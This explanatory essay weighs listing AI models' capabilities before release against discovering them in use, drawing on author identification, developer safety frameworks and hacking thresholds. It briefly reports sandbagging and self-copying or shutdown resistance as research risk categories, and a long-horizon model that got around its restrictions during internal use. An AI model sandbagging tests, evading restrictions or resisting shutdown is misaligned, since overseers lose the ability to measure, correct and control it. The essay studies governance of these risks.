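# Listing an AI model's capabilities before release, or discovering them afterwards

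## What it means for a capability to be unlisted

An unlisted capability is something an AI model can do that its release documents do not mention. Companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, publish these documents with each new model to describe what it can do. Users then try other things, and some of them work. Developers and regulators disagree about how many of these capabilities anyone could have listed in advance.

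The journalist Kelsey Piper found an example in April 2026. *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* (Piper, 2026) describes how she pasted 125 words of an unpublished column about a foreign television series into Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and asked who wrote them. Claude named her, while ChatGPT guessed Matt Yglesias and Google's Gemini guessed Scott Alexander, both well-known bloggers. Piper had switched off the memory feature, and Claude gave the same answer when a friend ran the test on his own computer. SFist's *Writer discovers Claude Opus can identify her from 125 words of unpublished* (2026) reproduced her first post about it, dated 17 April, the day after Anthropic released the model.

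Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* (2026), released with the model, is 231 pages long and includes chapters on cyberattacks, election integrity and honesty. According to *125 words, no account cues*, a post on the programmers' site dev.to, Anthropic does not document writer identification as a feature. One post is weak evidence that no such documentation exists, and Piper does not report whether anyone at Anthropic already knew the model could identify writers.

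### Capability and propensity

A capability is what a model can do under some workable set of prompts, tools and settings, whether or not it usually does it. A propensity is what the model tends to do in ordinary use. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) defines the two terms in nearly the same words. Piper's tests showed both. When she gave Claude her old college application essay, the model tended to refuse because the request looked like an attempt to identify a student, but with a longer prompt it named her again. The refusal was a propensity, and identifying her was a capability. A tester who stopped at the refusal would not have recorded either one correctly.

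Capabilities and propensities also need different mathematics. Psychometricians model the chance of passing a test item as a curve that rises with the difference between a person's ability and the item's difficulty, so more ability never lowers the chance of passing. A propensity, however, can be too weak or too strong for a task. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) therefore gives each task a lower and an upper bound, and an AI model does best when its propensity falls between them. The paper measured four propensities, including risk aversion and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on subjects one knows nothing about. Systems with similar capabilities but different propensities performed differently on tasks, in ways that the propensity scores predicted.

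A low test score may mean that the model lacks the skill, or that it has the skill but does something else when tested. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists how to tell these cases apart among its open research questions.

Elicitation means getting a model to perform at its best through better prompts, tools, extra computation or further training. Sometimes this takes very little work. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) gives the standard example, in which telling models to "think step by step" let them solve whole categories of mathematics problems they otherwise failed. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test showed and what the same model can do with better elicitation. A latent capability is one that a released model already has but that nobody has yet drawn out.

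### When a model can do something

All of this depends on what it means to say that a model "can" do something, which is unclear. One approach, taken in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026), stays close to the measurements and defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar test items. That protects against reading too much into one lucky or unlucky answer, but a model can also be reliably right for the wrong reason. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, illustrate this with a prompt that tells the model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model gives the correct answer without doing any addition. They also point to real cases, such as GPT-4's success on a set of cause-and-effect questions that it had largely memorised.

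The philosophers Harding and Sharadin base their solution on an old analysis of human abilities, which holds that a person can do something if they would do it if they tried. In their version, a model *M* can do a task X if and only if there is some set of background conditions (prompt format, sampling settings and so on) under which, reliably across instances of X, *M*'s output succeeds if it is best explained as directed at X. More loosely, a model can do X if it would reliably succeed once somebody had set it up properly.

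"Directed at X" stands in for trying, and it does not require the model to have intentions. Harding and Sharadin propose an external test in which the output should change when a change to the input matters to the task, and stay the same when it does not. A model that is adding 23 and 34 will give a new answer when 23 becomes 24, and the same answer when "what is 23 + 34?" becomes "what is the sum of 23 and 34?". The model that repeats 57 on command fails the test because its answer stays the same when 23 becomes 24.

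According to the analysis, a few worked examples at the top of a prompt mostly get the model to attempt the right task, while prompting it to reason step by step raises the chance that the attempt succeeds.

Piper's discovery holds up fairly well under this test. A reader of her essay suggested that the model might name her because she has played this guessing game in public before, in which case it would name her whoever wrote the text. Piper had varied the genre, which should not change the answer, and the model still named her from a school report, a film review and, with about 500 words, a fantasy novel. Other people have since tried it with their own writing, which should change the answer. FlowingData's *Writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026) reports that the model identified the columnist Megan McArdle from 1,132 words of an unpublished novel. Stevens, who calls himself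 one of the most minor personalities on the internet, writes in *Claude knows who you are* that it identified him too. But the model could not name friends of Piper's who publish little, and it attributed one friend's messages to Piper herself. The evidence therefore supports the claim that the model can often identify people who have a good deal of writing online, but not the broader claim that it "identifies authors".

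The definition has a known problem. Suppose training produced a model that never attempted hate speech under any prompt. Most people would say it had lost the ability, yet "if it tried, it would succeed" might still be true of it. Harding and Sharadin respond by requiring that the route to the task be practically available to the model, which they measure by the probability of the outputs that would count as taking that route. This requirement seems right, though it turns a yes-or-no question into one of degree.

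### A model that succeeds only after further training

Degree matters even more when a model fails at a task under every prompt anyone tries, but succeeds after further training on a few thousand examples (fine-tuning). Did the original model have the capability?

Harding and Sharadin hold that, strictly, a success after fine-tuning does not count as the original model's success. They identify a model by its architecture and parameters, and fine-tuning changes the parameters, so the success belongs to a different model. They soften this in a footnote, saying that if the extra training took very little computation compared with the original training, the success is indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability. They add that the amount of computation could measure how hard the ability is to elicit.

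Some experiments favour the softer reading. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) found that fine-tuning often puts a thin "wrapper" over abilities the model already has. When the researchers removed the wrapper, performance on the original task came back. This is better evidence that fine-tuning doesn't delete old abilities than that it never adds new ones. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, warns against treating fine-tuning as a removable layer over a neutral core, because it changes the same parameters that hold the model's knowledge and skills.

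*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a precise way to state the disagreement. Let *P*(*q*) be the probability that the model solves problem *q* within a fixed computing budget. Success is effectively impossible when *P*(*q*) is below a tiny threshold ε, and reliable when it is above a higher threshold δ. In between, the model succeeds occasionally, which the paper does not count as capability. Under this definition, training that raises *P*(*q*) from between the thresholds to above δ sharpens something the model already had, while training that raises it from below ε creates something new. In practice, however, a tester who has watched a thousand failures cannot distinguish a success rate of one in a million from zero.

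The line between drawing out a capability and creating one is blurred, and the best available guide is how much the training cost. If cheap training is enough to produce a capability, it was probably latent in the model, and the developer could have found it before release. A capability that takes long and expensive training is better credited to a new model.

### The same model in different surroundings

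People usually use an AI model through a product whose software gives the model instructions, tools and perhaps an internet connection. In *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, written at the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues use the word "affordances" for the resources and opportunities a system has to affect the world. They distinguish three kinds of capability based on these affordances.

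Absolute capabilities are everything a system could do given any hypothetical set of affordances. A trained chatbot has the absolute capability to converse even when no computer is running it. Contextual capabilities are what the system can do in its current situation. A system that could browse the web but has no internet connection lacks the contextual capability to browse. Reachable capabilities are the contextual ones plus those the system could gain through its own actions. For example, GPT-4 may fail to add two six-digit numbers, but with a web browser it could open an online calculator and get the sum.

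Apollo's scheme mostly agrees with Harding and Sharadin's. They discuss a model behind a content filter that blocks every harmful output, and conclude that the model keeps the general ability while the deployed product lacks it. In Apollo's terms, the capability is absolute but not contextual.

A list of absolute capabilities would have no end, because it would have to allow for tools that nobody has built yet. A list of contextual capabilities is far more manageable, but it can go out of date whenever the developer connects the model to something new. Sharkey and colleagues therefore want an audit each time a developer proposes to expand a system's affordances. Lin gives more modest advice that is easy to follow, which is to describe a capability along with the tools, surrounding software and sampling settings that go with it.

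### Four ways of being unlisted

A capability can be missing from the documents because the developer does not know about it. Developers write the training procedure, but training itself sets the billions of numbers that make up the finished model. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes a new model's capabilities as "discovered, not designed". *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) notes that the range of abilities that emerged from training on text surprised even the developers. CFG's *AI governance challenges part 1* compares testing to an Easter egg hunt in which nobody knows how many eggs there are.

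A capability can also be unlisted because the maker knows about it and leaves it out, as has happened with hardware. In early February 2019, Google announced that owners of its Nest Secure home alarm could now speak to Google Assistant through the alarm's hub, the Nest Guard. The hub therefore contained a microphone, which Fortune (2019) reported was missing from the published specifications. Android Central's *Don't let Google and Nest off the hook for their hidden mic* (2019) found it missing from the user manual as well. Google said that the microphone "was never intended to be a secret" and called the omission an error. It also said that the microphone had never been on and was there to allow for later features such as detecting broken glass. Somebody at Google had put the microphone in the device, so one more line in the specifications would have listed it, whereas the developer of a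 language model has no parts list to check the specifications against.

Sometimes a list includes a kind of task but not the level that the model reaches. An entry such as "reasoning" would not have told a historian that a user of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would solve a Napoleonic cipher in six hours, as The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) describes. Similarly, "image understanding" covers the ability of OpenAI's earlier model o3 to work out where someone took a photograph, but a reader could not have predicted it from that entry. Levels can also jump between versions. The commentator Zvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, counted fast, reliable author identification among the things that previous models had failed to do, and only a week earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had attributed Piper's own film review to the wrong writer. Anthropic's staff may have tested the older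 model on authorship and missed the change in level, or they may never have tested it and not known of the capability at all. An outsider cannot tell which, and the remedy differs because retesting old tasks would help only in the first case.

Finally, a capability may arise only after release, when someone adds tools or trains the model further, so even a complete and honest release document could not list it. Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that AI systems' capabilities increasingly derive from their scaffolding (the software around a model that gives it tools, memory or repeated attempts) and from the computing power that runs them, as well as from the model. By contrast, on Harding and Sharadin's account, when step-by-step prompting improved the arithmetic of models already in use, it drew out a latent capability that the original list had missed rather than creating a new one.

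### What the lists list

Much of the argument about listing goes wrong because people have different documents in mind. The simplest is a table of test results, where each skill listed is as narrow as the test for it. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7* lists scores of 41% on chess puzzles and 32% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems.

A system card, the long report that a developer publishes with a model, covers both skills and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 names software engineering and financial analysis among the model's strengths, then reports tests of its safeguards, its honesty and its effect on users' wellbeing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, opens its summary with evaluations for severe risks. The cards also cover propensities. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub*, which condenses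 the cards, reports that Claude Sonnet 5.5 mentioned hidden changes in its own work 96.2% of the time when researchers asked for a summary. Developers' safety policies are narrower. The twelve that METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares list thresholds, the points at which a specific capability would pose a severe risk and require new protections.

Legal documents tend to record purposes rather than abilities. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document the tasks a model is meant to perform, which may be a poor guide to what it can do. The record of processing under Article 30 of the GDPR covers purposes, categories of data, recipients and safeguards. An entry could accurately state that a chatbot company processes users' messages to answer them, without mentioning that the model can work out who wrote the messages.

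There are three positions on what to do about capabilities that no list contains. Some people want developers to list what a model can do, especially anything dangerous, before outsiders can use it. Others prefer to learn from use, arguing that no test team can match the variety of the public; CFG quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that some abilities come to light only after a million people have the model. Supporters of auditable records expect surprises under either policy, and ask developers to keep enough information about a system's purpose, construction and use for an investigator to work out afterwards what happened.

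## The case for listing capabilities before release

Most supporters of listing capabilities before release want developers to check for a handful that might kill thousands of people or cause damage on a similar scale, rather than compile a complete list. If a model has any of these capabilities, they want the developer to hold it back until protections are ready.

### The argument and its premises

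The argument starts from the claim that some capabilities could cause severe harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on the most dangerous capabilities, counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures people in the thousands, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The usual examples are a model that helps someone with basic training make a biological weapon and a model that breaks into well-defended computer systems by itself. The claim holds if a later model might be able to do these things, even if no current model has been shown to.

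Another argument is that some of this harm is permanent. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that older high-risk industries developed their safety practices by learning from accidents. That method requires accidents small enough to learn from, and an engineered pathogen or an AI system outside human control may leave no chance to try again. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, disputes this for models available only through the developer's own service, arguing that people would probably notice small-scale misuse first and the developer could then withdraw the model. This is fairly convincing for hacking, where a series of minor break-ins would give some warning. It is less convincing for biological weapons, because the first successful attack could be catastrophic, and it does not apply to open-weight models,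 because nobody can recall the copies.

The developer is also the only one that can be sure of testing a model before release, because outsiders need its permission. OpenAI's framework offers independent testing "when available and feasible". When Stelling and colleagues rated twelve companies' safety frameworks, none scored above 25% for letting outsiders check its test methods, and all scored zero for promising not to interfere with what external evaluators report. The developer therefore has a duty that nobody else can carry out, but it also assesses its own work. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, describes Anthropic's newest safety reports as valuable but criticises them for still relying largely on self-reporting.

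The last premise is that testing finds enough to matter, a much weaker claim than that it finds everything. OpenAI calls any single round of testing "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may do in real use. Success on a test is therefore better evidence of what a model can do than failure is of what it can't, and developers can act on the successes.

A rough calculation shows why supporters think this is enough. Suppose a model has a dangerous capability with probability *p*, tests would reveal it with probability *q*, and acting on the result would avert a loss *L*. Testing and waiting are worthwhile when *p* × *q* × *L* is greater than *C*, the loss they cause. If *L* is thousands of lives, a modest *q* is enough. The premise about permanence matters because *L* would be much smaller if the developer could stop the harm early by withdrawing the model. But nobody has published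 real figures for the calculation, and Stelling and colleagues found no company that states the risk it will accept as a probability multiplied by a severity.

### Who holds this view, and how firmly

Holden Karnofsky, who now works on Anthropic's policy, developed the idea with METR in 2023. Karnofsky (2026) recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a company would declare it unsafe to train a model with capability X without protections Y, and that this declaration would push the company to build Y in time. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, a group of AI companies promised to publish policies of this kind. Twelve had done so when Stelling and colleagues rated them, and six, including the French company Mistral, had not. California now requires large developers to publish such a framework and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it.

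Companies differ on whether release has to wait. OpenAI says it will not release a model above its "High" threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. It allows itself an exception if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with weaker protections. OpenAI may then lower its own protections, provided that it says so publicly, keeps them stronger than the competitor's, and does not meaningfully add to the overall risk.

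In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if other developers did not, but it kept its commitment to look for dangerous capabilities. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models if it has a clear lead, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make a strong case for safety. GovAI thought it better for Anthropic to be honest about these constraints than to keep a promise it would not follow, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse.

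### From threat to threshold to test

OpenAI's framework shows most clearly how a company builds its list. Staff begin with a threat model, an account of how a capability would lead to severe harm. They track the capability only if the risk meets five criteria:

- There is a plausible causal path to the harm.
- Someone can build a test that closely follows the danger.
- The harm is severe.
- The harm is new, in that nobody could bring it about in the same way with the tools of 2021.
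- The harm is either immediate or impossible to remedy.

Three areas currently qualify: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI systems that speed up AI research.

Requiring a test keeps a danger that nobody can yet measure off the main list, however bad it is. OpenAI puts some of these dangers into a separate group for further research. They include a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, and sandbagging, which means performing differently on a safety test than in real use.

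OpenAI then sets thresholds for each tracked area that describe what a model could do or help someone do. In biology, a model reaches the High threshold if it gives a person with basic technical training enough help, beyond what 2021 tools offered, to create a known threat. One way to reach the Critical threshold is to enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. A model at High needs safeguards before release, and a model at Critical needs them during development as well.

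OpenAI then tests the model. For biological weapons, specialists have written questions that cover five stages, from the first idea to the weapon's release. Each automated test has a score, fixed in advance, which indicates that the model may have reached a threshold. Testers want to measure what a determined attacker could get out of the model, so they use the highest settings, the best available scaffold and a version that almost never refuses, since refusals would hide what the model can do. A committee of senior staff reads the results and can ask for slower work, such as laboratory studies, before OpenAI's leadership decides.

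Anthropic has moved away from tests fixed in advance. In 2024 it concluded that they might miss emerging risks, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand. Staff must instead argue from whatever evidence is best at the time. The version of the policy from July 2026 has four thresholds. A model crosses one of them if it can:

- significantly help people with basic training to make chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential;
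- replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to make new ones;
- sabotage sensitive work, because people rely on it heavily, in ways that raise the odds of a later global catastrophe;
- automate or dramatically speed up research in fields such as weapons development or AI itself.

The research threshold shows how hard such thresholds are to define. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automation. Doubling means fitting two years of compounding progress into one. If a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, effective scale grows ninefold, so a doubled year would bring 9 × 9, or 81-fold, growth. Anthropic revised the definition in April and again in July, and admits that the threshold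 "has proven difficult to operationalize". Anthropic (2026) also acknowledged on its policy updates page in February that it was becoming increasingly difficult to confidently rule out that a model had crossed an earlier version of the threshold, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Stelling and colleagues found that version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework was the only one of the twelve to cover all four of the main risk areas they looked for. They also found it vaguer than version 2.0, which defined a dangerous acceleration of AI research with an example, twice the rate of 2020–2024. Version 3.0 refers only to a substantial acceleration over historical rates.

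The table compares what the three companies set thresholds for.

| Capability | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hacking | No | Yes | Yes |
| Automated AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Acting against human control | Yes | Under research | Exploratory only |
| Manipulating people | No | Dropped in April 2025 | Yes |

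### Risks that nobody has named yet

The European Union has tried to widen what developers look for. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but signing it is one way for a company to show that it meets the AI Act's duties for models that pose systemic risk. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework. All of them must assess four risks named in the Code: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

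Signatories must also list other risks, beyond those four, that the model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. They draw on what they know about the model and similar ones, including incidents and evidence from monitoring after release, and then decide which of the risks are systemic. Their testing must include open-ended work that looks for unexpected behaviour, the limits of the model's capabilities and emergent properties. Of these requirements, open-ended testing comes closest to a search for capabilities that nobody has thought of.

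Outsiders may find it hard to judge how well companies list capabilities before release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), for example, is the public summary of the framework that the Code requires, and also serves as the company's framework under California law. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature, especially for models whose capabilities depend on prompts and tools, and that most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios.

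### Claude Mythos Preview

The best case for listing capabilities before release came in April 2026. Anthropic found in pre-release tests that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was far better at hacking than its predecessors. Because of this dangerous capability, the company changed its plans and decided against a general release. Instead, it gave the model to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their own software.

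Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in Mythos' ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in its ability to find them. On that estimate, the restriction could gain months, not years, before other models caught up. Anthropic itself released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use on 9 June, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Two months may still help software maintainers a good deal, since attackers cannot exploit flaws that maintainers have already repaired.

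The episode is better evidence for testing before release than for deciding in advance which few capabilities matter. None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's policy concerns hacking, and the policy's changelog lists no removal of one since the February rewrite, so there was probably none in April either. Anthropic found the capability because it tested for more than its thresholds covered, and it restricted the model without a hacking threshold that required it to.

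OpenAI had a threshold for hacking ability when it faced a similar decision. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how, after a few days of tests in August, the company could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the Critical level. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal. OpenAI tightened its security, began monitoring Astra wherever it worked as an agent, and paused internal work that did not meet the new controls.

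Under the framework, OpenAI should halt further development of a model that has reached Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards. But the company had concluded only that it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level, and it continued developing the model under stricter controls. Because the level was defined beforehand, staff at least knew which result called for action, and outsiders could compare what OpenAI did with the rule.

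### Feared capabilities and all the others

Critics of these lists object that they record what developers fear, which is only a small part of what models can do. Someone who read every threshold in the table would not learn that Claude Opus 4.7 could recognise Kelsey Piper's prose. Makers of open models choose what to list in much the same way. In *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) list nine areas they tested by hand before releasing a model built by Swiss public institutions. All nine concern ways of doing harm, including weapons, hacking, disinformation, harmful health advice and defamation of private people.

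Supporters can answer that developers need to list only dangerous capabilities. OpenAI did not announce that its model could read a Napoleonic cipher, and the omission harmed nobody. A developer that tried to catalogue every harmless skill would also have less time to test for weapons-related capabilities. This is a good defence of short lists, but the lists must still be reasonably complete about danger, and companies disagree about which capabilities are dangerous.

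A company can remove a capability from its list without any model having become less capable, and persuasion is the clearest example. OpenAI tracked it until April 2025, then removed it, saying that it did not fit the criteria for severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole. OpenAI may be right that persuasion fails the criteria, but it set those criteria itself. A commentary on the change, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, replies that OpenAI's old Critical threshold for persuasion described something that no response by society could deal with, and that a company should track risks long before they become problems. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework does include a threshold for harmful manipulation.

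Author identification could expose a whistleblower or a dissident, but it is unlikely to injure thousands of people at once, so it falls well below OpenAI's definition of severe harm. A list meant to guard against catastrophe can omit it without failing at that purpose. But the people exposed would get no warning, and a developer can judge how dangerous a capability is only after noticing that the model has it. Developers therefore need to search for unknown dangers as well as list known ones, and to keep searching after the public starts using the model.

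### How companies score on looking for new risks

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues rated companies on whether they promise such a search. They work at SaferAI, which assesses AI companies' risk management, and they took their 65 weighted criteria from practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A company's framework scores 0% on a criterion it does not mention and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

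Two equally weighted criteria cover new risks after release. The first is whether the company has a process specifically for finding new areas of risk, or new routes to harm within known areas, once a model is in use. Meta and Cohere scored 50%, the Emirati company G42 scored 25%, and the other nine companies scored 10% or less. The second is whether the company has a way to use such discoveries to update its risk analysis. Meta scored 75%, G42 scored 25%, and no other company scored above 10%. The two scores average 63% for Meta, 25% for G42 and Cohere, 10% for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and 5% for Anthropic.

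Even Meta's process has gaps. The company describes periodic workshops and threat-modelling exercises but does not say how often it holds them. It takes up a new risk only when a model could carry out a harmful scenario from start to finish, which Stelling and colleagues consider a high bar.

Scores for the period before release were even lower. No company scored above 10% for committing to an open-ended search for unknown risks, and nine scored zero. In an early version of its framework, OpenAI promised a team effort to identify new categories of risk as they emerged. In the current version, it commits only to reviewing its categories periodically or when it learns something significant. The reply that only dangerous capabilities need listing therefore depends on a search that most companies have not promised to conduct.

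Companies may be doing more than their scores reflect, because Stelling and colleagues scored only written commitments. They ignored other evidence, including 2022 research in which Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming, where testers try to provoke harmful behaviour without a fixed script. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which is relevant to G42's place near the top. The overall scores show little about how well companies monitor for new risks after release, because that monitoring counts for one-eightieth of the total.

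The researchers rated version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since replaced. The current version requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and to explain in each one how it decides which catastrophic risks to assess. Readers can now check why a risk is listed, but the policy still contains no explicit promise to search for new kinds of risk.

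## The case for discovering capabilities in use

The argument for learning from use usually starts with a story about GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, when Dario Amodei was its vice-president of research. Amodei told the story at a conference, and *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators* (Matuschak, 2023) quotes a press report of it. While training GPT-3, staff were surprised to find that it could speak Italian and write Python code. After the release, they learned from a user's tweet that it could also make websites in JavaScript. Amodei concluded that a developer has to give a model to a million people to discover some of what it can do.

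Discovering what GPT-3 could do probably took fewer than a million users. AIhub collected posts from July and August 2020 in which early users showed each other what they had found, including horoscopes and a poem in the style of Robert Burns. One user said they had just been given academic access, which suggests that OpenAI was still limiting who could use the model. Within a year, something close to the user's discovery had become a selling point. By May 2021, slides by OpenAI's Mira Murati, published by the GoldLab Foundation (2021), listed website layouts made from a written description among GPT-3's uses.

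Amodei also took the story as a warning that a developer could build a model that is very good at cyberattacks and not know it. He was still calling models "very unpredictable" in 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*. CFG, which repeats the remark about a million people, uses it to argue for liability rules and hardware controls, not for earlier release. The claim that users will discover capabilities needs several more steps before it supports releasing a model to see what they find.

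### Why users find what testers miss

What a model can do depends on who is using it and with what. Engineers in older fields take this for granted. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) point out in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that these engineers assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot specify in advance the conditions in which it will be used. Kelsey Piper's test of Claude needed an unpublished column, a writer with plenty of work online, and somebody who knew the right answer. A professional tester could have put those together, but would first have had to think of the question.

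Users also far outnumber testers. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) puts Claude's monthly users at 18.9 million in early 2026. If one user in a million would think of a particular test, about 19 people would try it in a month, while a team of 100 randomly chosen users would have roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of including anyone who would. Real test teams are not random, and a biologist hired to ask about pathogens will do better than the public, so the calculation applies only to abilities that nobody asked a tester to look for.

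Supporters add that most surprises are harmless or useful. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) lists some of the less expected uses of Claude, such as interpreting dreams, analysing football matches and getting hints for crosswords. This is weak evidence for "most", because Anthropic chose which examples to publish, just as GPT-3's users chose what to post. Even if most surprises are harmless, one serious discovery could outweigh thousands of them. The argument therefore holds only if the developer releases the model gradually and watches closely enough to notice a serious discovery while the damage is still small. If it can do that, a month of limited use may well teach it more than another month of testing.

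The obvious objection is that discovering capabilities in use can harm people, including some who may never have used the model, such as an anonymous writer whose text somebody else pastes into Claude. A small first release exposes fewer people, and a longer delay also does harm because people go without whatever the model does well. These points reasonably answer the objection where the harm is minor and falls on users who can stop using the product. They don't answer it for the anonymous writer, who gets no say and no compensation.

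### OpenAI's iterative deployment

OpenAI has turned this argument into a policy called iterative deployment. It releases a series of increasingly capable systems and uses what it learns from each one to make the next one safer. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from March 2025, bases the policy on a view of how AI progresses. If AI jumped suddenly from toy problems to world-changing systems, developers would learn little from today's models about those later systems, and could prepare only by treating weak models with great caution. OpenAI says it took this approach with GPT-2, which it initially held back for fear of malicious uses. It now expects each system to be somewhat more useful than the last, which would let lessons carry over from one model to the next and give society time to adapt.

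The case for discovering capabilities in use depends heavily on whether progress is smooth. Claude's ability to identify authors from their prose seems to have improved sharply between two neighbouring versions, so experience with the older one would have been falsely reassuring. Particular skills can jump like this even when progress is gradual on average, and a jump in hacking would matter much more than one in identifying authors.

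OpenAI's account of its own history is also in dispute. Ijaz reports in *Former OpenAI Policy Lead Accuses The Company Of Altering Its AI Safety* that a former policy lead questioned whether the company was revising it. OpenAI has since changed the passage. The earlier version, which Zvi quotes in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, called the caution of that period "disproportionate" and said that OpenAI "didn't release" GPT-2, without the word "initially". The word matters because holding a model back and releasing it later is an early case of gradual release, not the opposite policy.

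The policy has exceptions. If a model's risks outweigh its benefits, OpenAI says it may keep the model in a controlled setting, limit it to trusted users, or release only the tools and technologies that the AI has developed. It also says that before publishing a model's weights, a developer should consider how a malicious person could modify them.

In July 2026, OpenAI restated the policy after problems with a model built to work alone for long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the model, in limited use inside the company, got around restrictions that had stopped earlier models. OpenAI's existing tests had not caught this behaviour, and the company concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". The episode supports watching a model in use, but since limited internal use was enough to find the problem, it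 supports a monitored trial more strongly than a public release.

### Narayanan and Kapoor on context

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar position by a different argument. In *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay from March 2024, they argue that nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click. The harm comes from the web page behind the link, which the model has no information about, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead rely mainly on email scanners and lists of dangerous addresses.

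They allow exceptions for material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children, and they limit the argument mainly to deliberate misuse. Cullen O'Keefe's *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) replies that some protections belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. The phishing argument is strongest when an attacker splits the work into innocent-looking pieces. It is weaker for a model that can carry out a whole attack, because that model handles the harmful web page as well as the email.

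Narayanan and Kapoor want developers to keep testing, and they want testers to give early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do, such as using AI to automate every stage of a phishing attack, from choosing the victim to hiding the traces. They think outsiders should lead this work. Developers have a reason not to look for such capabilities, because a developer that finds one and cannot prevent its misuse has to admit that it is releasing the model anyway.

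*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, draws on work by Marchant and Stevens to argue that trying to establish risks beforehand suits AI poorly, because the risks are so hard to identify before anyone uses the system. It favors resilience, which means preparing in advance to limit the damage from harms that nobody predicted. It mentions Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, "Sydney", which behaved erratically in long conversations that its developers had evidently not expected, and Google's Gemini image generator, which nobody seems to have tested on historical figures. Both failures came to light in use, but a tester could probably have found either one in an afternoon, so they may be evidence of careless testing more than of the limits of testing.

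A better example is a sepsis prediction tool that looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help a doctor who has not yet spotted the infection. Using the tool showed that it lacked a listed capability, and learning this is as important to a hospital as discovering an unlisted one.

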